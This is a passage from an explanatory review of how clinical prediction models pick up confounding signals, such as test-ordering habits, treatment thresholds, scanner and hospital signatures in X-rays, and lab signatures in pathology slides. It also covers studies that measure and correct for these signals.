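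Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, ran a check of this kind on their own model. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within two years. The training data were 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. The researchers tried to keep ordering habits out of the inputs by using only 39 routine measurements, averaging repeats from the same day and filling in every missing value. The inputs therefore didn't show which tests staff had ordered on a given day, but they still showed how many days had tests and how far apart those days were.

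The full model had an average AUROC of 0.734. A model given only the number of measurements and the time they spanned scored 0.649, nearly two thirds of the way from chance to the full model's score. Some of that performance may come from the labels, since patients who visit more often have more chances to have a complication recorded.

A patient's results and the amount of testing carry some of the same information, so this does not mean that two thirds of the full model's accuracy came from testing patterns. The researchers also shuffled the inputs, so that a potassium value might appear where haemoglobin belonged. The amount of testing stayed the same, but the score fell to 0.57, and they concluded that the model relied on the values themselves. That is probably mostly right, since the score should have fallen less if the model mainly tracked the amount of testing. However, the shuffled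 inputs were unlike anything in training and could have disrupted the predictions regardless of what the model normally relied on.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model would estimate each patient's probability of dying, and doctors would admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still chose logistic regression, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

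Another method in the project learned rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals routinely sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The model's inputs included asthma but not the intensive care that followed, so the rule linked the lower death rate to asthma.

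The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned from the same records that asthma lowered risk. They knew of several ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma input or retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about the patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment and did well, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. Nobody could read the networks to find out. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but as a single visible number that anyone could change.

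### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues later went back to one of the project's datasets with a model that was both accurate and readable. The data covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.9% died, and described each patient by 46 features such as age, temperature and asthma. The model was a generalised additive model, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j).

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The function g turns this probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The baseline is β₀, and each f_j is a risk curve for one feature. To score a patient, the model takes the height of the age curve at the patient's age, does the same for the other 45 features, adds these heights to the baseline and converts the total back into a probability. The curves can take whatever shape fits the data, whereas in a logistic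 regression they have to be straight lines.

A sum of separate curves can't express the fact that one feature matters more in the presence of another. In these data, for instance, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The researchers therefore added terms for selected pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

A heat map can show each pair term, but 46 features make 1,035 pairs, too many to inspect. The method first fits the single-feature curves, then ranks the pairs by how well they explain the error left by the curves. The number of pairs to keep was chosen using cross-validation, which tests the model on data held back from fitting. The final model has ten pairs, so it can be shown in 56 graphs, 46 curves and ten heat maps.

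The finished model had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.854 without the pairs, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Neural networks in the original project had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model roughly matched them.

In a later analysis of the same pneumonia data, the asthma graph again showed a lower risk, with the odds of death reduced by 20%. This lowers the estimate for an otherwise average patient from 10.9% to 8.9%. A doctor who knows that the asthma patients did better because they received intensive care can set the asthma term to zero, which restores the 10.9%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. If asthma raised the odds by a quarter, the estimate would be 13.2%. The size of that increase has to come from medical knowledge, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care.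 The correction would look like a mistake on the usual test, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care and survived.

Other graphs also reflected medical practice. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients got care earlier or more aggressively. Risk was also lower for patients with no blood urea nitrogen result (a measure of kidney function), presumably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. The heart rate graph partly reflected a convention for filling in forms. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was zero, which meant that it was unmeasured or assumed normal, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

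A model can be readable without showing what causes what. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves can change when developers add or remove features, because the model splits an effect among correlated features. If a developer deleted asthma from the data and retrained, the model could attribute part of its apparent benefit to wheezing or chronic lung disease. Editing the finished model avoids this, but someone still has to notice that a curve is wrong. The asthma rule was easy to catch because it was absurd, but a curve that is slightly too low would be much harder to spot. Researchers need other methods even to see what an opaque neural network has learned.

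### Jumps and humps at round numbers

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, developed a way to search for such curves automatically. They start from the premise that round numbers have no biological significance. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear, builds up in the blood as they fail, and the risk of death should rise smoothly with it. But doctors often start a treatment when a measurement reaches a round number. Suppose that 25% of untreated patients just below that threshold die, and that treatment reduces deaths to 15% among those just above it. The patients with slightly worse kidneys will then appear safer.

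The first test looks for jumps. The researchers fit an additive model whose curves come from decision trees and therefore consist of small steps. At each step they replace the jump with a straight line between the neighbouring points and calculate

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃),

where Y is the observed outcomes, X the patients' features, f the original curve and f̃ the straightened one. A large positive T means that the observed deaths fit a sudden jump better than a gradual change. The second test looks for risk that falls as a measurement gets worse. It follows the slope of the curve and finds where it switches from rising to falling. Only peaks count, because a valley usually marks the healthy range, as with sodium, where both very low and very high levels are dangerous. For both tests, the researchers refit the model on resampled data to see whether the feature persists.

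They simulated eight cases to check that treatment rules can produce these shapes, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence to a threshold. When the simulated doctors strictly followed a threshold that was too high, risk rose up to the threshold and then dropped suddenly. When they followed it loosely, the drop spread out into a hump. The simulations can't show that every hump in real data has this origin.

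The real data were the pneumonia records, from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and three successive versions of MIMIC, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. Creatinine gave the most striking result. Two standard intensive care scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL, and in APACHE II higher creatinine always means higher risk. In the newest version of MIMIC, the risk of death was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that range. The treatment records suggest that dialysis was the reason. Use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood around the clock, rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6.

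Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis might save more lives if hospitals offered it at lower creatinine levels. But the fall could also come from patients on long-term dialysis, who can live for years with very high creatinine and are sometimes in intensive care for an unrelated problem. The model adjusts for other recorded risk factors, but that may not be enough to separate these patients from people whose kidneys have just failed. The researchers say that establishing the cause would take prospective studies.

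Comparing the versions of MIMIC shows which patterns lasted.

| Measurement | Pattern | Change in later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | Risk rises steeply from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then levels off | The steep rise became much smaller |
| Age | Risk jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | The jumps at 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, but the one at 80 remained |
| Sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L | Present in all three versions |
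| Creatinine | Risk falls at very high levels | Stronger in the newest version |

Patients with sodium above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk than patients at 145, the upper end of the healthy range. Above 150, doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Human biology didn't change between the versions, so the shifts in the other curves probably reflect treatment, although the mix of patients may have changed too. The versions also share some patients, which would make real changes look smaller. Researchers can use a sharp threshold as a natural experiment to study the treatment's effect, but these tests only identify where a rule seems to have affected the curves.

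### When the pattern is safe to use

All these patterns are real. Pneumonia patients with asthma did survive more often, and people tested at 4 am did die sooner. Agniel and colleagues object to treating such signals as noise, because an order at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and impression of the patient, which often appear nowhere else in the record. They suggest that insurers could use the signals to estimate life expectancy. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think that models built on doctors' actions could help hospitals plan staffing. The patterns are good enough for purposes like these, provided that the hospital keeps testing and treating patients as before. For example, a manager predicting how many beds will be free next week doesn't need to know why asthma patients do well.

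The evidence on what happens when practice differs is mixed. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on 7,762 intensive care patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data, to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of measurements. The first set of inputs was mainly the latest values. The second added trajectories, such as whether a value was rising or unstable, and the third added observation patterns, meaning how often and when staff took measurements. On later patients at the same hospital, trajectories raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870, and observation patterns raised it to 0.876. At 204 other hospitals, trajectories raised it from 0.790 to 0.819, but adding observation patterns then gave 0.818.

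When Pike trained on data from many hospitals instead of one, observation patterns did help, both at hospitals left out of training and back in Boston. This was true even with a training set no larger than the original. As well as physiology, hospitals seem to share some habits, such as staff checking more often on patients who worry them. A model trained at a single hospital can't separate these shared habits from local custom. The patients also differed between the two databases, so Pike could not show that variety in practice was why the patterns helped.

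*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term *clinical presence shift* for a change in when and what staff record, even if the patients and their outcomes stay the same. A hospital that moved its routine blood tests to 4 am would cause one overnight. Pike simulated such a shift by deleting measurements at random. With half of them left, using observation patterns no longer clearly improved predictions, and with a quarter left it made them worse. Retraining on equally sparse records restored the benefit but somewhat reduced accuracy on complete records. New data can therefore repair the model after a protocol change, but only once the hospital has collected enough of it.

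Retraining helps much less when the prediction itself changes the treatment. Suppose that 8% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they go to intensive care and that 20% would die at home. The model's estimate of 8% is correct as long as nobody acts on it. If the hospital sends these patients home because of it, 20% of them die. A model retrained on those deaths would predict a high risk for asthma patients, and the hospital would go back to admitting them. The next retrained model would then predict a low risk again.

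The model estimates what happens to such patients under the usual care, but the decision to admit depends on what would happen without that care. No test on past records would reveal the error, even with a temporal split, because the hospital treated the later patients by the same rule. The sodium and creatinine curves carry the same risk. An accurate model trained on MIMIC would rank some of the sickest patients below moderately ill ones, and a hospital that set its priorities by that ranking could withdraw the treatment that had kept the sicker patients alive.

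Predictions can also distort the data less dramatically. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because they suspect a serious illness. The result is normal and the doctor stops suspecting it, but a model trained on test orders still predicts a high risk. The doctor may then order more tests to find out what the model has detected, and those orders enter the record.

Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise an alarm about patients whom doctors were already treating. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second model for this problem by also scoring it only on predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems, so the model's performance did not come merely from information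 in those orders.

The label is harder to protect because an alert can prompt a doctor to place orders that count towards the Sepsis-3 label. A false alarm could therefore help produce the label that seems to confirm it. Recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the four systems introduced the new model, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four had already been using alerts from the old model, so the earlier rates may have included the same effect.

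## X-ray models that read the scanner and the hospital

An X-ray is a picture of the body, but like a list of test orders, it also reflects decisions by hospital staff. They choose which machine takes the picture, how the patient stands or lies, and which marker goes in the corner, and all of these choices affect the pixels. If the sickest patients tend to go to one machine, a network meant to find disease can do well by recognising the machine.

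The claim that a model "reads the scanner" can mean three things. The image may *contain* information about the scanner, so that a classifier can be trained to identify it. The model may *represent* that information, so that a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, can recover it. Or the model may *use* the information, so that its prediction for the same patient would change if the image had come from a different scanner. Each requires the one before it, but a model can represent the scanner and ignore it when predicting disease.

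### Twenty predictions from a hip X-ray

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) tested all three claims on about 23,600 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. About 3% showed a fracture, according to software that searched the radiologists' notes. The data also included five traits of each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 variables about the hospital's process, including the scanner, the department, the technician, the date and whether the order had priority.

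They fed each image into Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and took the 2,048 numbers it computes just before its final layer. They condensed these to ten numbers per image and used them to fit a separate model for each of 20 targets: fracture, the five patient traits and the 14 process variables. The AUROC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for scanner brand, 0.79 for priority order and 0.78 for fracture. All 20 models did better than chance, even those for things that happened after the X-ray, such as how long a radiologist took to read it. The perfect score for scanner model is slightly less impressive because the task was only to tell the two most common scanners apart.

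These scores show that a hip X-ray contains information about the scanner, and that the fracture model represents this information, because it worked from the same ten numbers. The scanner was the largest source of variation among the images and the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. Inception-v3 had not trained on these X-rays, so its ability to separate the scanners can't have come from fracture labels. It could separate them because the machines produce images that look different.

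Using this information could greatly improve a fracture model's predictions. The process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image alone, and adding the image to them did not help.

### The same fractures against harder comparisons

Badgeley and colleagues tested whether the fracture model used the information by changing which patients it had to tell apart. Suppose an emergency department's scanner takes 1,000 X-rays, 60 of which show a fracture, and a clinic's scanner takes another 1,000, of which 10 do. A model that predicts fractures using only the scanner's identity gets an AUROC of 0.69, because 60 of the 70 images with fractures come from the emergency department, compared with only about half of the other images.

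A matched test set keeps all 70 fractures but compares them with only 70 images without one, 60 from the emergency department and 10 from the clinic. The scanner is as visible as before, but half of each scanner's images now show a fracture, so the same model scores 0.50. A model that detects the fracture itself would do about as well as it did before. Matching is the decisive step because it shows whether the fracture score depends on anything besides the scanner. A probe for the scanner can't show this, since it would succeed on both test sets.

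The researchers did this with the real records by matching each of the 207 fracture images in the test set to the non-fracture image with the most similar recorded variables. They left the model unchanged. The table gives the published AUROCs. The counts of flagged images come from the study's preprint, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), where an image is flagged if its predicted risk is above roughly 3%.

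| How the non-fracture images were chosen | AUROC | Fractures flagged | Non-fractures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all patient traits | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

The model flags about three quarters of the fractures in every row, since the fracture images are the same each time, but its false alarms rise from 23% to 63% of the non-fracture images. When patients without fractures have similar records to the fracture patients and went through the same scanners, the model flags them almost as often as it flags the fracture patients. Matching on age and sex alone, which is all that many datasets allow, would not have revealed this.

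Institutional practice explains only part of the fall from 0.77 to 0.52. Matching on patient traits lowered the score to 0.67, and some of those traits, such as age, are real risk factors. The effects of patient traits and institutional practice also overlap, because matching on symptoms happened to even out the fracture rates between the two most common scanners. The final figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may still have a little genuine skill.

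When the researchers predicted fracture from all the patient and process variables together, adding the image raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.91. This suggests that the model may have learned something about fractures. The image may also have filled in details of hospital practice that the records lacked, since the department was missing for a third of the images.

The model was also weak. It had only 572 fracture images to learn from, and the researchers shrank every picture to 299 by 299 pixels, a size at which a fine crack can disappear. They ran the same matching test on a stronger model built by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model had about twice as many training images, 12% of them with fractures, and used close-ups of the hip joint at much higher resolution. The Adelaide records offered fewer variables to match on, so the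 test was easier to pass. Still, the comparison suggests that a network relies on cues from the scanner when it can't detect the fracture well enough.

A hospital might not mind where a model's accuracy comes from if the model works alone. But a radiologist who combines the model's score with what they already know may count the same evidence twice. For example, a radiologist who hears that the patient fell will raise their estimate, even if the model's score already reflects signs in the image that the patient is high-risk. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the image score and the patient traits as independent. The formula scored 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that used both kinds of information together. The loss is small, but the radiologist also doesn't know what the image score means.

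### Two hospitals in one test set

Several of the same researchers had already found a similar problem with pneumonia. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

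A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score can be higher than both because AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of the pooled pairs, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so a model can rank those pairs correctly just by identifying the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scored 0.861. On images from Indiana, where identifying the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 0.815.

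A separate network, trained to recognise the hospital, correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the corners would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

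The same thing happened inside Mount Sinai, where a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The researchers worked out only afterwards that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model trained and tested at a single hospital could still have used the department to help predict pneumonia.

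To test directly whether the pneumonia network used the hospital an X-ray came from to make its predictions, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on the two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
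|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network's score on images from the two hospitals rose as the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, whichever hospital had the higher rate. A network that used only the lungs should have scored about the same in every row, so this is good evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The Indiana column supports the same conclusion but is much less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

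The original gap in pneumonia rates came partly from labelling practice. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so these patients probably did have more pneumonia. But the software that labelled the images also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The network therefore learned to associate Mount Sinai with a higher pneumonia rate that was partly due to a looser labelling rule.

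### Shortcuts that survive a change of hospital

When COVID-19 arrived, many developers collected images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another, so a model could label every image correctly by recognizing its source. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind, using positive images largely from figures in scientific publications and negative images from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. A second set of models, trained on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, also performed poorly on images from elsewhere.

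DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-or-right marker of a COVID-positive image with that of a negative one, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved towards the class that the new marker usually appeared with. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that a model uses such cues, because the swap left the patient's lungs unchanged.

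Testing a model at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that deep convolutional networks, the type used in the COVID-19 models, can learn to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. This ability carries over to images from another source. If sex and beam direction correlate with infection in both places, a COVID-19 model could rely on them and still pass the external test. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

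Treatment can also create a shortcut that works across hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained networks to detect collapsed lungs and tested them separately on patients with and without drains. The AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. On NIH images, which the networks had not been trained on, the gap was wider, at 0.81 against 0.66. Doctors may be more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see, so the drain may not explain the whole gap. Either way, the networks did worse on the untreated patients, who have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

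More careful data collection helps with some of this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searched four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three collections that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positive images from one of those three, BIMCV, but combined them with negatives from another collection, which may have been enough to bring the problem back.

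### Knees, beer and refried beans

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans, which no knee X-ray could plausibly show. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of arthritis. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, according to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts the number of X-rays at more than 25,000 and quotes the researchers as saying that the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

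Differences between the clinics are the likely explanation. Suppose people near one clinic drink less beer than people near another, and the two clinics use different machines. A network that can tell the machines apart will then predict beer drinking better than chance. Hill and colleagues found that their networks could exploit differences in equipment and markers of the clinical site, and could learn the year an X-ray was taken. A knee X-ray also gives some indication of age and weight, which may be related to diet, so differences between clinics may not explain all of the accuracy.

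The researchers tried to remove these cues, with only marginal success. When they prevented a network from learning one, it learned another that it had not used before. Overlapping cues would produce this result. If a clinic replaces its scanner one summer, for example, the site, manufacturer and year become correlated, so correcting for site alone leaves the other two cues in place. Matching has the same limitation because researchers can match only on recorded variables.

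The beer result shows that knee X-rays contain information that correlates with people's habits, but not that a network trained to grade arthritis uses that information. It is useful as a warning against mistaking a network's predictions for medical discoveries. Nobody will believe that a person's knee shows whether they like beans, but if the same network had "predicted" who would later need surgery, the result could easily have passed for a finding about joints.

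### Radiology models in 2026

The networks in these studies are old and small by current standards. Radiology developers now often start from a foundation model, keep its representations fixed and train a small classifier on top, much as Badgeley and colleagues did with Inception-v3. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models, including general-purpose ones and several for pathology. For each chest X-ray, they listed the ten images that one model represented as most similar to it, then counted how many of the ten also appeared on the list for another model.

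On average, two models had fewer than one of the ten in common. Their agreement depended more on the X-ray's dataset and viewing angle than on the patient's condition. The researchers also asked two radiologists which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, and no model matched their choices significantly better than chance. The models do represent disease, since classifiers that used their internal numbers worked well for 14 chest findings. But how an X-ray was taken still seems to shape a modern representation more than the illness does.

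Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, studied models that learn from X-rays together with their reports. Simple probes could recover an image's source from the models' fixed representations, although "source" here meant a folder label in a public dataset, which may or may not correspond to a hospital. The researchers also tried several ways to remove this information, and the method that removed the most also damaged performance on the medical task the most. This could mean that the models had been using the source, or equally that the method erased medical information along with it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods that aim to separate these two kinds of information.

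These results concern what information current models represent, while the evidence that models use it still comes mostly from the older networks. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), which looks for the parts of a chest X-ray model that carry out a shortcut, describes the phenomenon as established but the mechanism as still unestablished. Researchers could run a matching test without knowing the mechanism, but they would need records of how each image came about. In 2019, Badgeley and colleagues noted that the largest public X-ray datasets had no such records. One of the collections that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used, with X-rays from 79 sites, lists the scanner's manufacturer, so researchers could now run at least part of the hip-fracture test on a current model.

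## Pathology models whose representations group slides by hospital

To examine a tumour under the microscope, laboratories preserve the tissue, cut a thin slice and stain it, and many then scan the glass slide. The standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. Laboratories differ at every step. A thicker slice looks darker, a different dye shifts the colours, and each make of scanner processes the image in its own way. These differences give a hospital's slides a recognisable look, or signature, that is unrelated to the patients' illnesses.

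Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, found that slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, carry signatures of the institutions that contributed them. These signatures persisted after attempts to standardise the colours, and they biased estimates of accuracy. *Biased data, biased AI* tested two networks on TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. A network trained on everyday pictures identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and one with the same structure, trained to classify cancers, did so with over 86% accuracy. Some of that gain may come from recognising the cancer, which narrows down the institution because institutions contributed different cancers.

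Pathology foundation models learn from millions of small image patches without any diagnoses. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recipe. The software takes two large and eight small crops from each patch, changes their colours at random, and trains the network to give matching outputs for crops of the same patch. All ten crops come from the same slice, stain and scan, so the signature these leave in the image helps the network match them. The random colour changes weaken this signature but don't remove it, and without diagnoses, nothing in the training favours similarities in tissue over similarities in dye.

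### Counting a patch's neighbours

Two patches are neighbours if a model's representations of them are similar. In 2025, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used this to measure what a model's representation is organised by. They took 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five hospitals and five cancers, each from a different organ. For each patch they found the 50 nearest neighbours and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its hospital. They added up both counts over all the patches and divided the first total by the second. The result is the robustness index:

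index = (both + cancer only) / (both + hospital only),

where "both" is the number of neighbours that match in both respects.

Suppose a colon cancer patch has ten neighbours. Four are colon cancer patches from the same hospital, one is a colon cancer patch from another hospital, three are patches of other cancers from the same hospital, and two share neither cancer type nor hospital. Five neighbours share the cancer type and seven share the hospital, so the index is 5/7, or 0.71. An index above 1 means that neighbours share the cancer type more often than they share the hospital.

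Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. For the other nine, a patch's neighbours were more likely to share its hospital than its organ. A logistic regression on the representations correctly identified which of five hospitals a patch came from 93% to 99% of the time. On Phikon-v2's representations, it identified the hospital correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

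The hospital a patch came from also influenced classification mistakes. De Jong and colleagues gave each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When this was wrong, they checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. The breast and colon patches they used came from all five hospitals, so about a fifth of the misleading neighbours should have shared the patch's hospital by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

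Logistic regression weighs each number in the representation separately, so it could in principle ignore those that reflect the hospital. However, it was also wrong more often on the patches that the neighbour method got wrong because of the hospital. This is weaker evidence, since some patches are hard to classify by any method.

### PathoROB uses a different scale

Several of the same researchers went on to build PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres, published in June 2026. Its index has the same name but leaves out neighbours that match in both respects:

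PathoROB index = biology only / (biology only + hospital only).

"Biology" means cancer type in some of its datasets and tumour versus normal tissue in another. The colon cancer patch above has one neighbour of the first kind and three of the second, so it scores 1/4, or 0.25, instead of 0.71. An even balance between biology and hospital scores 1 on the older scale and 0.5 on this one, which has a maximum of 1. A score of 0.8 is therefore poor on the older scale and fairly good on this one. The two studies also used different patches and numbers of neighbours, so no formula converts one score into the other.

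PathoROB's index also ignores neighbours from the same slide, because each slide has its own signature. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven models on nine prostate slides from one Dutch hospital. Simple classifiers identified a patch's slide 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. HistoEncoder had the strongest slide signature but was also the best at grading cancer on slides it had not been trained on.

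The 20 models in the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to Ebbert and Della Corte's summary. The scores are averages over several datasets, and a model can score much lower on a single dataset. Phikon-v2 scored 0.019 on Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides from Dutch hospitals. This means that of every 1,000 neighbours that shared either the hospital or the tissue type but not both, 981 shared the hospital and 19 shared the tissue type. BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the benchmark, reports that classifiers could identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

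Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692. But Li and colleagues at the diagnostics company Caris Life Sciences trained HERO on about 575,000 slides from one laboratory, and it scored 0.892, higher than the 0.861 of Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million. They had balanced HERO's training patches so that common tissue didn't dominate, but they did not measure the effect of this separately.

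Training on slides can make the grouping by hospital worse. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) included a general image model, DINOv2-B, as a control. It scored 0.561 on Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although nearly all of those 12 were better at telling tumour from normal tissue.

### Recolouring slides and realigning representations

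The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours every image to match a reference. The Reinhard method matches the average and spread of the colours, while the Macenko method first estimates how much of each dye is present. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues applied both before passing patches to the models in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024). For most models, a simple classifier could still identify the source more than 80% of the time among five TCGA contributors, and more than 97% of the time between two Dutch hospitals.

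They also tested whether a tumour classifier would use the signature, with a design much like the X-ray experiment that moved pneumonia cases between hospitals. In one training set, half of each Dutch hospital's patches showed tumour. In the most extreme one, every tumour patch came from the first hospital and every normal patch from the second. The test set reversed this arrangement. Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training but fell below the 50% expected from guessing after the extreme version, because the classifiers had learned to use the hospital as the sign of a tumour.

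Stain normalisation helped when the training data were unbalanced, but accuracy in the extreme case stayed below 50%. Normalisation can also make results worse. *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* tested classifiers on patients from Erlangen, a hospital that supplied no training data. With the foundation model UNI, the average AUROC was 0.761 on the original images and 0.688 after Macenko normalisation. Colour carries some medical information, and recolouring may remove part of it.

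Batch correction adjusts the representations instead of the images, for example by giving each hospital's representations the same average and spread. In the PathoROB study, it substantially reduced errors due to the hospital but did not eliminate them, even when combined with stain normalisation. De Jong and colleagues had expected difficulties because hospitals treat different patients. If one hospital sees more advanced cancers, its average patch should look different, and forcing the averages to match would erase that real difference along with differences caused by the dye.

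### Training on the same tissue, scanned many times

One way around this problem is to keep the tissue fixed and vary the staining and scanning. PLISM, a public dataset, contains 46 types of human tissue stained under 13 protocols and scanned on seven machines, which gives 91 versions of the same 16,278 locations. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used PLISM to fine-tune seven existing models with a method called SPECTRA.

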